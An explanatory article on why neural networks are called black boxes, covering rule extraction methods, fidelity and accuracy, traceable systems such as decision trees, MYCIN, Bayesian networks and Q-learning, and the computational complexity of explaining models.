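# Why neural networks are called black boxes, and how rules are extracted from their activation patterns

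## Neurons, activations and rules

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a loan application, into an output by doing arithmetic with a large set of stored numbers. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets these numbers by adjusting them example by example until the outputs are mostly right. Anyone with access to a trained network can list every number in it, but they cannot tell from the list why one applicant got the loan and another did not. This is roughly what people mean when they call neural networks black boxes. Rule extraction is a family of methods for deriving readable statements of the form "if these conditions hold, the network gives this output" from a trained network.

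*Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023) collects 89 papers on feedforward networks, in which numbers flow one way from input to output, and dates the earliest rule-extraction method to 1988. Many more methods followed in the 1990s. Interest then declined until deep learning made the opacity of networks a practical concern. Most of the methods in the collection suit small networks with few layers.

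### What a neuron computes

A neuron in a neural network takes several numbers as input, multiplies each by a weight, and adds up the products along with one more number, the bias. The weight determines how strongly an input counts and in which direction, and the bias shifts the total up or down whatever the inputs are. An activation function then converts the total into the neuron's output, called its activation.

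The most popular activation function, according to the textbook chapter *Multilayer Perceptrons*, is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU:

ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

A ReLU neuron leaves positive totals unchanged and turns negative totals into zero, so it is either off or on to some degree. Earlier networks mostly used the sigmoid, a smooth curve that maps any total to a value between 0 and 1.

Neurons sit in layers. The first layer of neurons works on the input, the next layer works on the activations of the first, and so on up to the output. The layers in between are "hidden", since their activations are neither the input nor the final output. Course notes from the French engineering school ESIEE, ESIEE's *Neural Networks*, give the formula for a network with one hidden layer:

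h = ReLU(xW₁ + b₁)

z = hW₂ + b₂

Here x is the list of inputs, W₁ is a table of weights with one column for each hidden neuron, b₁ is the list of their biases, and h is the list of their activations. The second line does the same kind of sum on h, without ReLU, to produce the output scores z. If the first line also left out ReLU, the two lines would combine into z = xW₁W₂ + b₁W₂ + b₂. This has one table of weights (W₁W₂) and one list of biases (b₁W₂ + b₂), so the network could do nothing that a single layer could not.

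Training finds the network's weights and biases by repeating three steps many times. A loss function measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct ones, backpropagation calculates how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly, and each weight then moves a little in the direction that lowers the loss. What a hidden neuron comes to respond to is a by-product of reducing the error, and no one chooses it.

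### A two-sensor alarm

A network small enough to work out by hand makes the rest easier to follow. Two sensors measure the same quantity, and their readings a and b each lie between 0 and 1. An alarm should sound when they disagree. The network has two hidden neurons and one output score:

h1 = ReLU(a − b)

h2 = ReLU(b − a)

score = h1 + h2 − 0.5

The alarm sounds when the score is above 0. The weights on a and b are 1 and −1 for the first neuron and −1 and 1 for the second, both hidden biases are zero, and the output bias is −0.5. (These values are set by hand. Training could reach the same behaviour with quite different numbers.)

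| a | b | h1 | h2 | Score | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.2 | yes |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 | −0.3 | no |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.2 | yes |

The first and last rows have the same score but opposite activation patterns, meaning records of which neurons are on and which are off.

A single neuron could not do this job. At the extreme readings, the alarm must be silent for (0, 0) and (1, 1) and sound for (1, 0) and (0, 1). This is the "exclusive or" function, or XOR, which Kang's lecture slides, *Deep feedforward networks*, use to show why networks need a hidden layer. Suppose one weighted sum, ua + vb + c, were enough. Silence at (0, 0) and (1, 1) requires c ≤ 0 and u + v + c ≤ 0, and adding these gives u + v + 2c ≤ 0. Alarms at (1, 0) and (0, 1) require u + c > 0 and v + c > 0, and adding those gives u + v + 2c > 0. These results contradict each other, so one weighted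 sum is not enough. The hidden neurons solve the problem by each handling one direction of disagreement.

### Rules

A rule has the form "if these conditions hold, the network gives this output". Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano (2026), in *Symbols and Neurons*, a review of explanation methods that use logic and other symbols, offer a toy example from medicine: IF age > 60 AND smoker = yes THEN risk = high. For the alarm, two rules and a default are enough:

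IF a − b > 0.5 THEN alarm

IF b − a > 0.5 THEN alarm

OTHERWISE no alarm

These rules reproduce the network exactly, for every possible pair of readings. They are what El Mekkaoui and colleagues call "oblique" rules, whose conditions mix several inputs in one inequality, as a − b > 0.5 does. The more common propositional rule tests each input separately, as in "IF a > 0.75 AND b < 0.25 THEN alarm". Other rules count conditions ("if at least 2 of these 3 hold") or use vague terms such as "high" and "low", which an input can satisfy to varying degrees.

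Rule extraction derives rules from a trained neural network. Stan and colleagues set three requirements for extraction in this broad sense: it must leave the network unchanged, its result must approximate the network's behaviour on the inputs of interest, and that result must have an explicit meaning that people can interpret. Because the result only has to approximate the network's behaviour, extracted rules can describe the network incorrectly.

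Explanations also differ in scope. A global explanation describes the network's behaviour over all inputs or a whole class of them, while a local one describes a single decision. In the alarm example, the second neuron is off near the readings (0.9, 0.2), so the score there is a − b − 0.5. This formula is an exact local explanation, but it fails as a global one. At (0.2, 0.9) it gives −1.2 and no alarm, whereas the network's score is 0.2 and the alarm sounds.

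### Looking inside, or only at the outputs

The standard classification of extraction methods comes from *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* (Andrews, Diederich and Tickle, 1995), which compares methods on five criteria: the form of the rules, their quality, the computation required, how easily the method carries over to other kinds of network, and "translucency", or how much of the network's interior the method uses. Of these criteria, later surveys mostly kept translucency.

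Layer-by-layer extraction, called "decompositional" in the literature, derives rules for individual hidden and output neurons from their weights and biases, then merges them into rules that run from inputs to outputs. For the alarm, it would start at the output. Since a − b and b − a have opposite signs, h1 and h2 are never both positive, so the score is above 0 exactly when h1 > 0.5 or h2 > 0.5. This gives two rules about neurons. The next step rewrites them in terms of the inputs, replacing h1 > 0.5 with a − b > 0.5 and h2 > 0.5 with b − a > 0.5.

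Input-output extraction feeds the network chosen inputs, records the outputs, and trains a separate program on these pairs to produce rules, without examining the network's interior. Researchers call this approach "pedagogical", with the network as the teacher. Diederich (2008), in *Rule Extraction from Support Vector Machines*, describes applying it to a support vector machine, another kind of classifier whose workings are hard to read. The machine had learned to recognise a target author's business news articles from the words in them. A decision-tree program, trained on the machine's classifications, produced seven rules with 17 conditions in total. Under one rule, an article is by the target author if the word stem "market" has a frequency value of at most 0.075 and "number" has one above 0.1.

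Each approach has drawbacks. Input-output extraction works on any model because it uses only the model's inputs and outputs. But a learner given only a few dozen pairs of sensor readings might place the alarm's threshold at a difference of 0.47 or 0.53, and nothing in its data would show the mistake. Layer-by-layer extraction can read the exact threshold, 0.5, from the output bias. It has to analyze every neuron, though, and El Mekkaoui and colleagues note that such methods assume activations take only a few distinct values after training, which the alarm's do not.

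Hybrid methods, called "eclectic" in the literature, use information from the neurons but produce rules that link inputs directly to outputs. For the alarm, a hybrid method might use the weights to determine that only the difference between a and b matters, then find the threshold by trying different readings.

Diederich, one of the survey's three authors, attributes the term "decompositional" to a 1994 paper by Mark Craven and Jude Shavlik and "eclectic" to the survey itself. *Explanation Methods in Deep Learning* (2018) traces the input-output approach to the same 1994 paper and its name, "pedagogical," to the survey.

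### Fidelity and accuracy

Extracted rules can be judged by their fidelity and their accuracy. Fidelity is the share of inputs on which the rules give the same output as the network, even when that output is wrong. Accuracy is the share of inputs on which the rules give the correct output.

Suppose a technician checks 100 pairs of readings and finds that the alarm network was right about 90 of them. One set of rules gives the same output as the network on all 100 pairs, including the 10 that the network got wrong, so its fidelity is 100% and its accuracy is 90%. A second set differs from the network on five pairs, all of which the network got wrong. Because there are only two possible outputs, the rules are right on those five pairs, and their fidelity and accuracy are both 95%. A third set differs on five pairs that the network got right, so its fidelity is also 95%, but its accuracy is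 85%. In general, the accuracy of the rules can differ from the network's by no more than the share of inputs on which their outputs differ.

The second set works better as an alarm, but the first describes the network better. *Am I Building a White Box Agent* calls this the fidelity–accuracy dilemma. Where the network errs, a rule cannot both match the network and be correct, so improving one measure lowers the other. Accuracy matters more if the rules will replace the network. Fidelity matters more if they are meant to show what the network does, which is the usual reason for extracting them, because a rule that corrects the network's mistakes hides those mistakes from anyone inspecting it. Craven and Shavlik (1995), in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, judged their extracted decision trees on both measures. Diederich's seven rules disagreed with the support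 vector machine on 2.3% of the articles used to fit them, a fidelity of 97.7% on those articles. This figure does not measure how often the rules or the support vector machine identified the author correctly.

High fidelity tends to cost simplicity. Take the alarm again, and assume that every pair of readings is equally likely. The alarm then sounds for a quarter of all pairs. The rule "IF a > 0.75 AND b < 0.25 THEN alarm", together with its mirror image for b and a, catches half of those alarms and never raises a false one, for a fidelity of 87.5%. More rules of the same type, with evenly staggered thresholds, fill in the gaps like a staircase under a slope. With k rules on each side the fidelity is 1 − 0.25/(k + 1), so three on each side give 93.75%, and reaching 99% takes 24 on each side, or 48 rules for what two oblique rules state exactly. Stan and colleagues describe the same tension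 in real systems, where compact rule sets miss edge cases and larger ones become unreadable. (A "rule" that the alarm never sounds would score 75% here, so a fidelity figure needs some care.)

Andrews and colleagues had two further criteria for the quality of rules, consistency and comprehensibility. Rules are consistent if those extracted after different training sessions classify new examples in the same way. Comprehensibility is measured in practice by counting the rules and the conditions in each.

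### Other kinds of explanation

Rule extraction is a method in explainable AI, the field that tries to make the decisions of AI systems understandable to the people who use or oversee them. Some methods in this field build models that are readable from the start, while others, including rule extraction, explain an opaque model after training. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) sorts the resulting explanations by type, including feature scores, counterfactuals, rules, examples and concepts.

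The alarm's decision for (0.9, 0.2) illustrates the differences. A feature score assigns each input a number for its influence on the output. One simple version measures how fast the alarm's score changes as each reading rises, and gives +1 for a and −1 for b. For an image, the same calculation on every pixel produces a heat map, or saliency map, that highlights the most influential regions. SHAP and LIME, two widely used methods, also produce feature scores but calculate them differently. A counterfactual describes a change that would have altered the outcome. For example, if a had been 0.7 instead of 0.9, the alarm would have stayed silent. The rule "IF a − b > 0.5 THEN alarm" also covers this decision, but unlike the scores and the counterfactual, it determines the outcome for (0.8, 0.1) and every other pair that meets the condition.

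Stan and colleagues think heat maps and feature scores often do not give people the reasons they want. In their example, a doctor may want an explanation in terms of medical conditions or risk factors, but a heat map shows pixel intensities. They do not claim that rules fix this automatically. A rule cannot be clearer than its terms, and its length and presentation also matter. Their review covers 273 studies published between January 2017 and June 2025. Of these, 79 extract rules or other symbolic descriptions from trained networks, and the other 194 build symbolic knowledge into the training or the network itself.

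## Systems whose decisions can be traced

Tracing a decision means writing down each step from the input to the output in terms that mean something outside the program. The steps in a neural network's arithmetic don't have that kind of meaning. Decision trees, expert systems and Bayesian networks are traceable, with reservations. Reinforcement learning is often listed with them, but it is a way of training a system, and whether anyone can trace the result depends on what the training produces.

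### Decision trees

A decision tree is a flowchart of tests. Each node tests one feature of the input, each branch corresponds to a result of that test, and each end point, or leaf, holds an output. A decision is a path from the first node, the root, to a leaf.

Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, take a small example from a textbook. The tree predicts whether a person will read or skip a post in a discussion thread, and it has four leaves:

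| Length | Thread | Author | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| long | – | – | skips |
| short | new | – | reads |
| short | follow-up | unknown | skips |
| short | follow-up | known | reads |

A dash means that the path does not test that feature. Suppose a known author writes a short follow-up. The root tests the length, and "short" leads to the test on the thread. "Follow-up" leads to the test on the author, and "known" leads to a leaf with the prediction "reads". The trace is also a rule:

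IF length = short AND thread = follow-up AND author = known THEN reads

Every path gives a rule like this, and every input follows exactly one path, so the four rules together reproduce the tree's decisions with 100% fidelity. This makes trees a convenient format for extracted rules.

The rule is correct, but one of its conditions is unnecessary. We can find it by checking which conditions exclude each "skips" leaf. "Short" excludes the first, which is for long posts, and "known" excludes the second, which is for unknown authors. "Follow-up" excludes neither, so the tree predicts "reads" for any short post by a known author, whatever the thread. Someone who reads the path might also think that being a follow-up counted towards "reads". If anything, it counts against "reads", since the tree predicts "reads" for every short post that starts a new thread but only for some short follow-ups.

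Redundant conditions of this kind are common. Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2020), in *On Explaining Decision Trees*, trained trees on public datasets with two programs and counted the paths that had at least one redundant condition. On average, these made up 32.1% of paths in trees from Interpretable AI, a commercial package which they limited to six levels of tests, and 46.9% in trees from ITI, an older program whose trees were mostly deeper. For some datasets, up to 98% of all possible inputs follow such a path.

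Making trees smaller does not eliminate redundant conditions. Izza and colleagues (2022) examined published trees from algorithms that search for the best possible small tree, and found redundant conditions in between 55% and 75% of the paths. One of these trees classifies tic-tac-toe positions and has a path with five conditions. Two of them, an x in the top right corner and an x in the bottom right corner, guarantee the prediction by themselves. For some functions, every tree has redundant conditions. One example is a function of 20 yes-or-no inputs that outputs 1 if any of them is "yes". A tree has to test the inputs one after another, so its longest path to a 1 contains nineteen "no" answers and a final "yes", although the "yes" alone guarantees the output.

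Izza and colleagues conclude from this that people should not regard decision trees as interpretable, as long as "interpretable" means that explanations are short. Much of their argument depends on that definition, because a path with redundant conditions is still a true account of what the program did. But it is a poor guide to what the prediction depended on, and they worry that a doctor who reads such a path might attend to symptoms that played no part. Their algorithm removes the redundant conditions from an entire tree in well under a second on average, and doing the same for a neural network is much harder.

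A tree's size is a harder limit to overcome. On a dataset for recognising letters, ITI produced a tree with 2,429 paths and a depth of 46. Anyone can trace one of its decisions in at most 46 tests, but few people would read all 2,429 paths to learn how it behaves in general. Only 6% of those paths were redundant, so trimming them would hardly help.

### Expert systems

An expert system applies rules that people have written, usually with help from specialists in the field. The rules are stored in a knowledge base, and a separate program, the inference engine, applies them to the facts of a case. In forward chaining, the engine starts from the known facts, applies every rule whose conditions hold, adds the conclusions to the facts, and repeats until nothing new follows. In backward chaining, it starts from a question and looks for rules that could answer it. Each condition it has not yet settled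 becomes a new question, and if no rule can answer it, the engine prompts the user for the answer.

MYCIN, a Stanford program from the 1970s, identified the bacteria behind serious infections and recommended drugs. It worked backward from possible conclusions to the evidence for them. Its Rule 009 is typical: if an organism is gram-negative (a result of a standard staining test) and is a coccus (round), there is "strongly suggestive evidence (.8)" that it is *Neisseria*. The 0.8 is a certainty factor, a measure of how strongly the conditions support the conclusion.

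*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, reproduces part of a consultation in which MYCIN's goal was to identify an organism. Rule 009 failed because the organism was a rod. Rule 003 could help, but it required the organism's category, so finding the category became the next goal. Rule 037 could supply the category if the organism was gram-negative, rod-shaped and facultative (able to live with or without oxygen), and if the patient had not caught the infection in hospital. MYCIN had already established the first three conditions but had no rule for the fourth, so it asked the user.

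When MYCIN asked a question, the user could type WHY instead of answering. MYCIN then printed Rule 037 in English, listing the conditions it had already established separately from the one it still needed. If the user typed WHY again, MYCIN moved up a level, explaining that it needed the category to determine the organism's identity, and printed Rule 003. The command HOW moved down the chain of reasoning to show how MYCIN had established a fact. When the user asked how it had established that the organism was facultative, MYCIN cited Rule 027, which gave 0.8 for "facultative" and 0.2 for "anaerobic". When the user asked the same about the gram stain, MYCIN replied "You said so" and gave the number of the question.

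Two design choices made this possible. During the consultation, MYCIN built a "history tree" that recorded each goal, the rules it tried for that goal, and whether each rule succeeded. WHY looked up the goal above the current one, and HOW looked up the rules and answers below it. The programmers had also composed all the rules from about 60 basic functions, each with an English template, so MYCIN could translate any rule automatically. The explanation therefore consisted of the same rules that had produced the result, and there was no second model that could differ from the first. (Forward chaining would leave a similar record. Given all four facts at the start, it would apply Rule 037 first and then use the category in Rule 003.)

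A traceable decision can still rest on bad reasoning. Lacave and Díez (2002), in *A review of explanation methods for Bayesian networks*, note that MYCIN's system of certainty factors later turned out to be inconsistent and could give wrong results. Checking every step of the arithmetic would not have revealed such an error.

### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network uses probabilities where MYCIN used certainty factors. Each node stands for a variable, such as whether a patient has a disease. An arrow from one node to another means that the second depends directly on the first, and the arrows may not form a loop. Every node has a table with the probability of each of its values, given the values of the nodes that point to it. A node with no incoming arrows has only a prior probability, which applies before any evidence arrives.

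The smallest useful example has two nodes, with an arrow from "disease" to "test result". Three numbers fill the tables. The disease affects 1% of people, the test is positive for 90% of those who have it, and it is also positive for 5% of those who do not. A patient tests positive. Bayes' theorem gives the posterior, meaning the probability of disease after taking the result into account:

P(disease | positive) = (0.01 × 0.90) / (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.05) = 0.009 / 0.0585 ≈ 0.154

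The trace is easier to follow with numbers of people than with probabilities. Of 10,000 people, 100 have the disease, and 90 of them test positive. Of the 9,900 healthy people, 495 also test positive. Only 90 of the 585 positive tests are therefore correct, so the patient has about a 15% chance of being ill.

A second test with the same error rates can be added to the network with its own arrow from "disease". If it is also positive, the same counting leaves 81 of the 90 ill people and about 25 of the 495 healthy ones, and the probability of disease rises to 77%. Because there is no arrow between the two tests, this calculation treats their errors as independent, so a false alarm on one does not make a false alarm on the other more likely. If the second test in fact always repeats the result of the first, it adds no information and the correct answer is still 15%, but the arithmetic would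 not reveal the mistake.

Arrows in a Bayesian network point from causes to effects, so reasoning from a test result to a disease goes against the arrow. *BayesL* (2025), which presents a language for querying these networks, calls this diagnostic reasoning. It distinguishes this from predictive reasoning, from causes to effects, and intercausal reasoning, from one cause to another. Larger networks mix all three, which makes them hard to follow.

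Even in ASIA, a standard teaching example of a Bayesian network with only eight nodes, evidence can link two diseases that no arrow joins. Tuberculosis and lung cancer both point to a node for "tuberculosis or cancer", which in turn points to the X-ray result. Suppose the X-ray is abnormal and the patient does not have tuberculosis. The abnormal X-ray makes "tuberculosis or cancer" more likely, and ruling out tuberculosis then makes lung cancer more likely still. Without evidence about the diseases' shared effects, ruling out one would not change the probability of the other.

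Sevilla, Babakov and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Bayesian Networks in Natural Language using Factor Arguments*, generate explanations much like that one automatically. They observe that even experts often find it hard to see how the evidence led to the result. Their method finds the routes along which evidence reaches the variable of interest, groups those that only make sense together, ranks them by strength, and turns the strongest into sentences. Users who evaluated the explanations on medical examples found them significantly more useful than those of an existing method.

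The number of routes can grow factorially with the number of variables, and the number of ways to combine them grows exponentially with the number of routes, so Sevilla and colleagues limited how many they combined. On seven networks with 5 to 37 nodes, they compared the probabilities implied by their explanations with those from a standard inference algorithm. The two sets rose and fell together closely, with a rank correlation of at least 0.92, but they differed by 0.07 to 0.14 on average. An error of 0.1 would turn the 15% in the disease example into 5% or 25%. The explanations therefore approximate the calculation, much as extracted rules approximate a neural network.

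Lacave and Díez describe two levels of explanation that help show where the difficulty lies. A micro-level explanation covers how one node's probabilities change in response to its neighbours, which is as easy to explain in a large network as in the two-node example. A macro-level explanation covers the main lines of reasoning from the evidence to the conclusion. They also think that Bayesian networks are inherently harder to explain than older systems like MYCIN, because the networks follow the laws of probability, while the older systems were designed to imitate how people reason.

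An alternative for very small networks is to list every possible case. One example in *Scaling the Explanation of Multi-Class Bayesian Network Classifiers* (2026) is diagnosing the type of a disease from a CT scan with two possible results and from heart rate and blood pressure, each low, normal or high. These findings have 18 possible combinations, so a single page could show the diagnosis for each. Thirty yes-or-no findings would have more than a billion combinations.

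### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error. It observes the state it is in, chooses an action and receives a reward, and training adjusts its choices to increase the total reward. This method of training doesn't require the result to take any particular form.

The simplest form is a table. Q-learning, a standard method, keeps one number Q(s, a) for every state s and action a. The number is an estimate of the total reward that will follow if the system takes that action and then acts as well as it can. After each action, the method updates one entry:

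Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count less. The learning rate α sets how far the entry moves towards its new estimate.

Imagine a robot in a corridor of four squares with a charger in square 4. Reaching the charger brings a reward of 10 and ends the run, and every other move brings 0. Let γ be 0.9 and α be 0.5. At some point in training, the robot moves right from square 2 to square 3. The entry for that move is 4, and the best entry for square 3 is 8. The new value is

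4 + 0.5 × (0 + 0.9 × 8 − 4) = 5.6

After enough runs, the table settles at these values:

| Square | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.29 | 8.1 |
| 2 | 7.29 | 9 |
| 3 | 8.1 | 10 |

In square 1, a move to the left leaves the robot where it is. Anyone can inspect the finished policy, which is the rule the robot uses to pick its actions. In square 2 it goes right, because that move has a value of 9 and going left has a value of only 7.29. The 9 is the reward of 10 discounted once, because the charger is two moves away. The 7.29 is the same reward discounted three times, because going left first makes the trip four moves long. There are only six entries, so anyone can check in a minute that the robot will head for the charger from every square.

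A table needs a row for every state, so it can't be used for most interesting problems. DeepMind's deep Q-network, which learned to play Atari video games in the 2010s, used screen images of 84 by 84 pixels. Even if each pixel could only be black or white, there would be 2⁷⁰⁵⁶ possible images. Deep reinforcement learning therefore replaces the table with a neural network that takes the state as input and either calculates a value for each action or chooses an action directly.

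The update looks almost the same, but it now adjusts the weights of the network, and each adjustment changes the values of many states at once. One can still see that the network gave "right" a 9 and "left" a 7.29. But the 9 now depends on thousands or millions of weights, so its origin is as hard to trace as in any other neural network. Reinforcement learning is therefore not transparent in itself, and some researchers extract decision trees from such policies to explain them.

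### Steps and reasons

A person can follow every step of a decision and still not know why the steps are right. William Clancey ran into this problem while building GUIDON, a program meant to teach medical students with MYCIN's rules. In *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of a 1983 article, he recalls being surprised by how little MYCIN's explanations could do for a student.

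One of Clancey's examples is a rule against prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. The drug settles in growing bones and permanently discolours the teeth, but neither fact appears in the rule. For a six-year-old, MYCIN could give a complete trace by showing the rule and the patient's age. A doctor with no other drug to offer would want to weigh stained teeth against an untreated infection, but could not do so from the trace, which leaves out the staining.

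Other gaps are harder to notice. One rule requires that the patient is over 17 and an alcoholic. The rule's author assumed that children are not alcoholics and added the age condition only to avoid asking about them, but a student could easily mistake age for a risk factor. The order of MYCIN's questions can also mislead. MYCIN tried the rules for a given goal in numerical order, which was the order in which people had entered them. Alcoholism appears in Rule 535 and steroids in Rule 543, so alcoholism came up first only because its rule was entered earlier. A student could mistake this order for a diagnostic strategy.

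Clancey addressed this by storing the missing knowledge alongside the rules. A demonstration program restated MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis as steps in a general account of infection, in which an organism enters the body, travels to a site, multiplies and causes symptoms. One rule linked alcoholism to *Diplococcus*, which normally lives in the mouth and throat. The program's explanation was that alcoholism can let organisms from there into the lungs and also makes the patient more susceptible to infection.

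This helps, but reasons have no obvious stopping point. Fully explaining the tetracycline rule soon requires the theory of chemical bonds. Clancey also found that physicians often could not justify rules they believed and followed. A satisfying reason may also be false. Medical students have long used the explanation that "bacteria eat glucose" to remember that low glucose in the spinal fluid points to bacterial meningitis. Biologists have since discredited that explanation, although the rule still works. Ten years after the original article, Clancey (1993) took a more modest view in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, arguing that such justifications help later readers understand why someone wrote a rule and how to improve it, but do not prove that the rule is correct.

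Trees, Bayesian networks and Q-tables have the same gap. The tree for discussion posts tests the author because that test fitted the training examples, and it contains no further reason. Every value in the robot's table depends on the reward, and the table would be just as easy to read if the programmer had put the reward in the wrong square. The two-node disease network gives the same answers with its arrow reversed, provided that "test result" has a 5.85% prior probability of being positive and "disease" has a probability of 15.4% after a positive result and 0.1% after a negative one. Someone who took the reversed arrow for a cause would wrongly conclude that the test result causes the disease. Lacave and Díez point out that an arrow in a Bayesian network is causal only if the network's builders made it so.

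Rules extracted from a neural network are harder to explain than MYCIN's. Clancey could ask experts about the tetracycline rule, and they knew that the drug can stain children's developing teeth. Nobody wrote the rules that a network follows, so there is no author to ask why a rule includes a particular condition.

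## Why a neural network is called a black box

A program can print every weight, bias and activation in a neural network, so nothing in it is literally hidden. People who call networks black boxes mean something else, and they do not all mean the same thing.

### What people mean by the phrase

In *How the machine 'thinks'* (2016), Jenna Burrell distinguishes three kinds of opacity. A company or government may keep a system secret to protect its business or stop people from gaming the system. People may lack the technical knowledge to read code. Or the computation may not match the way people reason, so that even a specialist with full access cannot explain it in meaningful terms.

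Suppose a website uses the four-leaf tree to predict whether someone will read a discussion post. If the site kept the tree secret, it would be a black box to users, but publishing it would let them see how it works. If the site published it only as program code, most users would not understand it, but anyone who could read code could explain it to them. Publishing a large neural network and having programmers explain its code would not make it understandable, because even its builders cannot say what most of its calculations represent.

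What would it take to overcome the mismatch? Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, distinguishes several things people might want from a "transparent" model. One is simulatability, which means that a person can go through every calculation from input to output in a reasonable time. Another is decomposability, which means that each input, weight and calculation has an intuitive meaning of its own. (Lipton's third notion, algorithmic transparency, concerns the training procedure, for example whether it is certain to arrive at a single solution.)

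A model can have one of these properties without the other. Each test in the letter-recognition tree with 2,429 paths has a meaning, but nobody can keep the whole tree in mind. Anyone with a calculator can work through a five-neuron network trained on unlabelled measurements without learning what any of its neurons stand for.

Lipton therefore argues that decision trees, rule lists and linear models are not inherently interpretable, since a deep tree or a long rule list can be less transparent than a compact network. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), a comparison of readable models, still uses these distinctions and limits the depth of its standard decision trees to keep them simulatable. Lipton also points out that people fail all these tests. Nobody can follow the steps in a colleague's brain, but the colleague's explanation of a decision may still be useful.

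### What makes the numbers hard to read

Size is the most obvious obstacle. A small network for reading handwritten digits might have 784 inputs (one for each pixel in a 28 by 28 image), 100 hidden neurons and 10 outputs, which makes 79,510 weights and biases. A person doing one multiplication per second without a break would need about 22 hours to classify one digit. With ten billion weights, each used once, it would take more than 300 years.

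Size rules out simulation, but people could still study a large network piece by piece if each piece had a meaning. Often the pieces don't. Here is a second network for the two-sensor alarm:

g1 = ReLU(a − b)

g2 = ReLU(a)

g3 = ReLU(b)

score = 2 × g1 − g2 + g3 − 0.5

This network gives exactly the same scores as the original for every pair of readings. At (0.9, 0.2), for example, the score is 1.4 − 0.9 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0.2. But it lacks the original's neuron for "b is higher than a". It calculates how far b exceeds a only through the combination g1 − g2 + g3, so anyone who examined the neurons one at a time would miss it.

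The neuron g2 also takes part in almost every decision, whatever the outcome. At (0.9, 0.2) it lowers the score by 0.9, which looks like evidence against an alarm, even though the high reading from a set the alarm off. Its effect makes sense only alongside that of g1, which counts the same reading twice toward an alarm. In large networks, a neuron may also respond to several apparently unrelated things, and researchers still disagreed in 2026 about how to interpret such "polysemantic" neurons.

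Another obstacle is that neurons interact. A ReLU network computes one weighted sum of its inputs as long as the same neurons stay on, but the formula changes when a neuron switches on or off. In the original alarm, increasing a makes an alarm more likely while the first neuron is on and less likely while the second is on. A network with 100 hidden neurons has up to 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) activation patterns, though real inputs reach only some of them. Researchers can convert such a network exactly into a decision tree, but the tree may need a path for every pattern that inputs can reach.

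Finally, training determines what a network does without recording why. Lipton recounts the case of a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and rated patients with asthma as *less* likely to die. Nobody chose this pattern. It came from the training data, in which asthma patients did die less often because hospitals had treated them more aggressively. If doctors had used the model to decide who needed treatment first, asthma patients would have lost the care that had kept them alive.

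### How hard it is to answer questions about a network

Whether a model is "readable" depends partly on the reader. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) avoids this problem by comparing types of models by how much computation it takes to correctly answer questions that a person affected by a decision might ask. The paper assumes that all inputs and outputs are yes-or-no values.

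Two of their questions matter most here. Let M be a model and x an input.

- A *sufficient reason* is a set of features whose values in x guarantee the output. Formally, M(x′) = M(x) for every input x′ that agrees with x on those features.
- The *minimum change* is the smallest number of features that must flip to change the output.

In the earlier example of a short follow-up post by a known author, only "short" and "known" matter to the prediction "reads". Together they are a sufficient reason for it, but neither is enough by itself. The minimum change needed to alter the prediction is one condition, since it would become "skips" if the author were unknown.

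The minimum change needed to flip a decision tree's output is easy to find. For each leaf with the opposite output, we count the conditions on its path that the input fails, and the lowest count is the answer. A neural network has no list of leaves to check. With 100 yes-or-no inputs, there are more than 17 trillion ways to flip exactly ten of them. A clever method might avoid trying them all, but no known method is fast for every network.

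Barceló and colleagues stated this precisely with complexity classes, which group problems by how the work grows with the size of the problem. Their results for trees, a single neuron and networks with several layers are as follows:

| Question | Decision tree | Single neuron | Multilayer network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can flipping at most k features change the output? | polynomial time | polynomial time | NP-complete |
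| Is this set of features a sufficient reason? | polynomial time | polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Is there a sufficient reason with at most k features? | NP-complete | polynomial time | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| With some features fixed, how many inputs get a "yes"? | polynomial time | #P-complete | #P-complete |

"Polynomial time", which computer scientists count as fast, means that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size, such as its square or cube.

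NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which a "yes" has a proof that can be checked quickly. For example, if someone claims that flipping three features changes a network's output, anyone can run the network on the new input to check. Finding those three features may be much harder. The NP-complete questions are the hardest in NP, and a fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for every question in NP.

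In coNP, a "no" answer has a quick proof. A single counterexample shows that a set of features is not a sufficient reason. The obvious way to confirm that a set is sufficient is to try every combination of values for the remaining features, and 20 features already have more than a million combinations. Σ₂ᵖ combines the two difficulties of finding a set of features and confirming that it holds for every combination of the rest. #P is the class for counting solutions, which computer scientists believe is harder still.

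Neural networks are hard to explain because they can imitate any logic circuit. For inputs of 0 and 1, ReLU(1 − x) computes "not x", and ReLU(x + y − 1) computes "x and y". A network can therefore encode a logic puzzle by outputting 1 only for inputs that solve it. A method that could quickly explain every network could also quickly solve every such puzzle.

All of this assumes that P, the class of problems with polynomial-time solutions, differs from NP. If they were equal, every yes-or-no question in the table would have a fast method, for networks as well as trees. Most computer scientists believe they differ, but The News International's *AI and P vs NP problem* (2026) still listed this as a major unsolved question at the end of November 2026. Basu and Sabin (2026) wrote about talk of unpublished discoveries in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, but there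 is no public proof either way.

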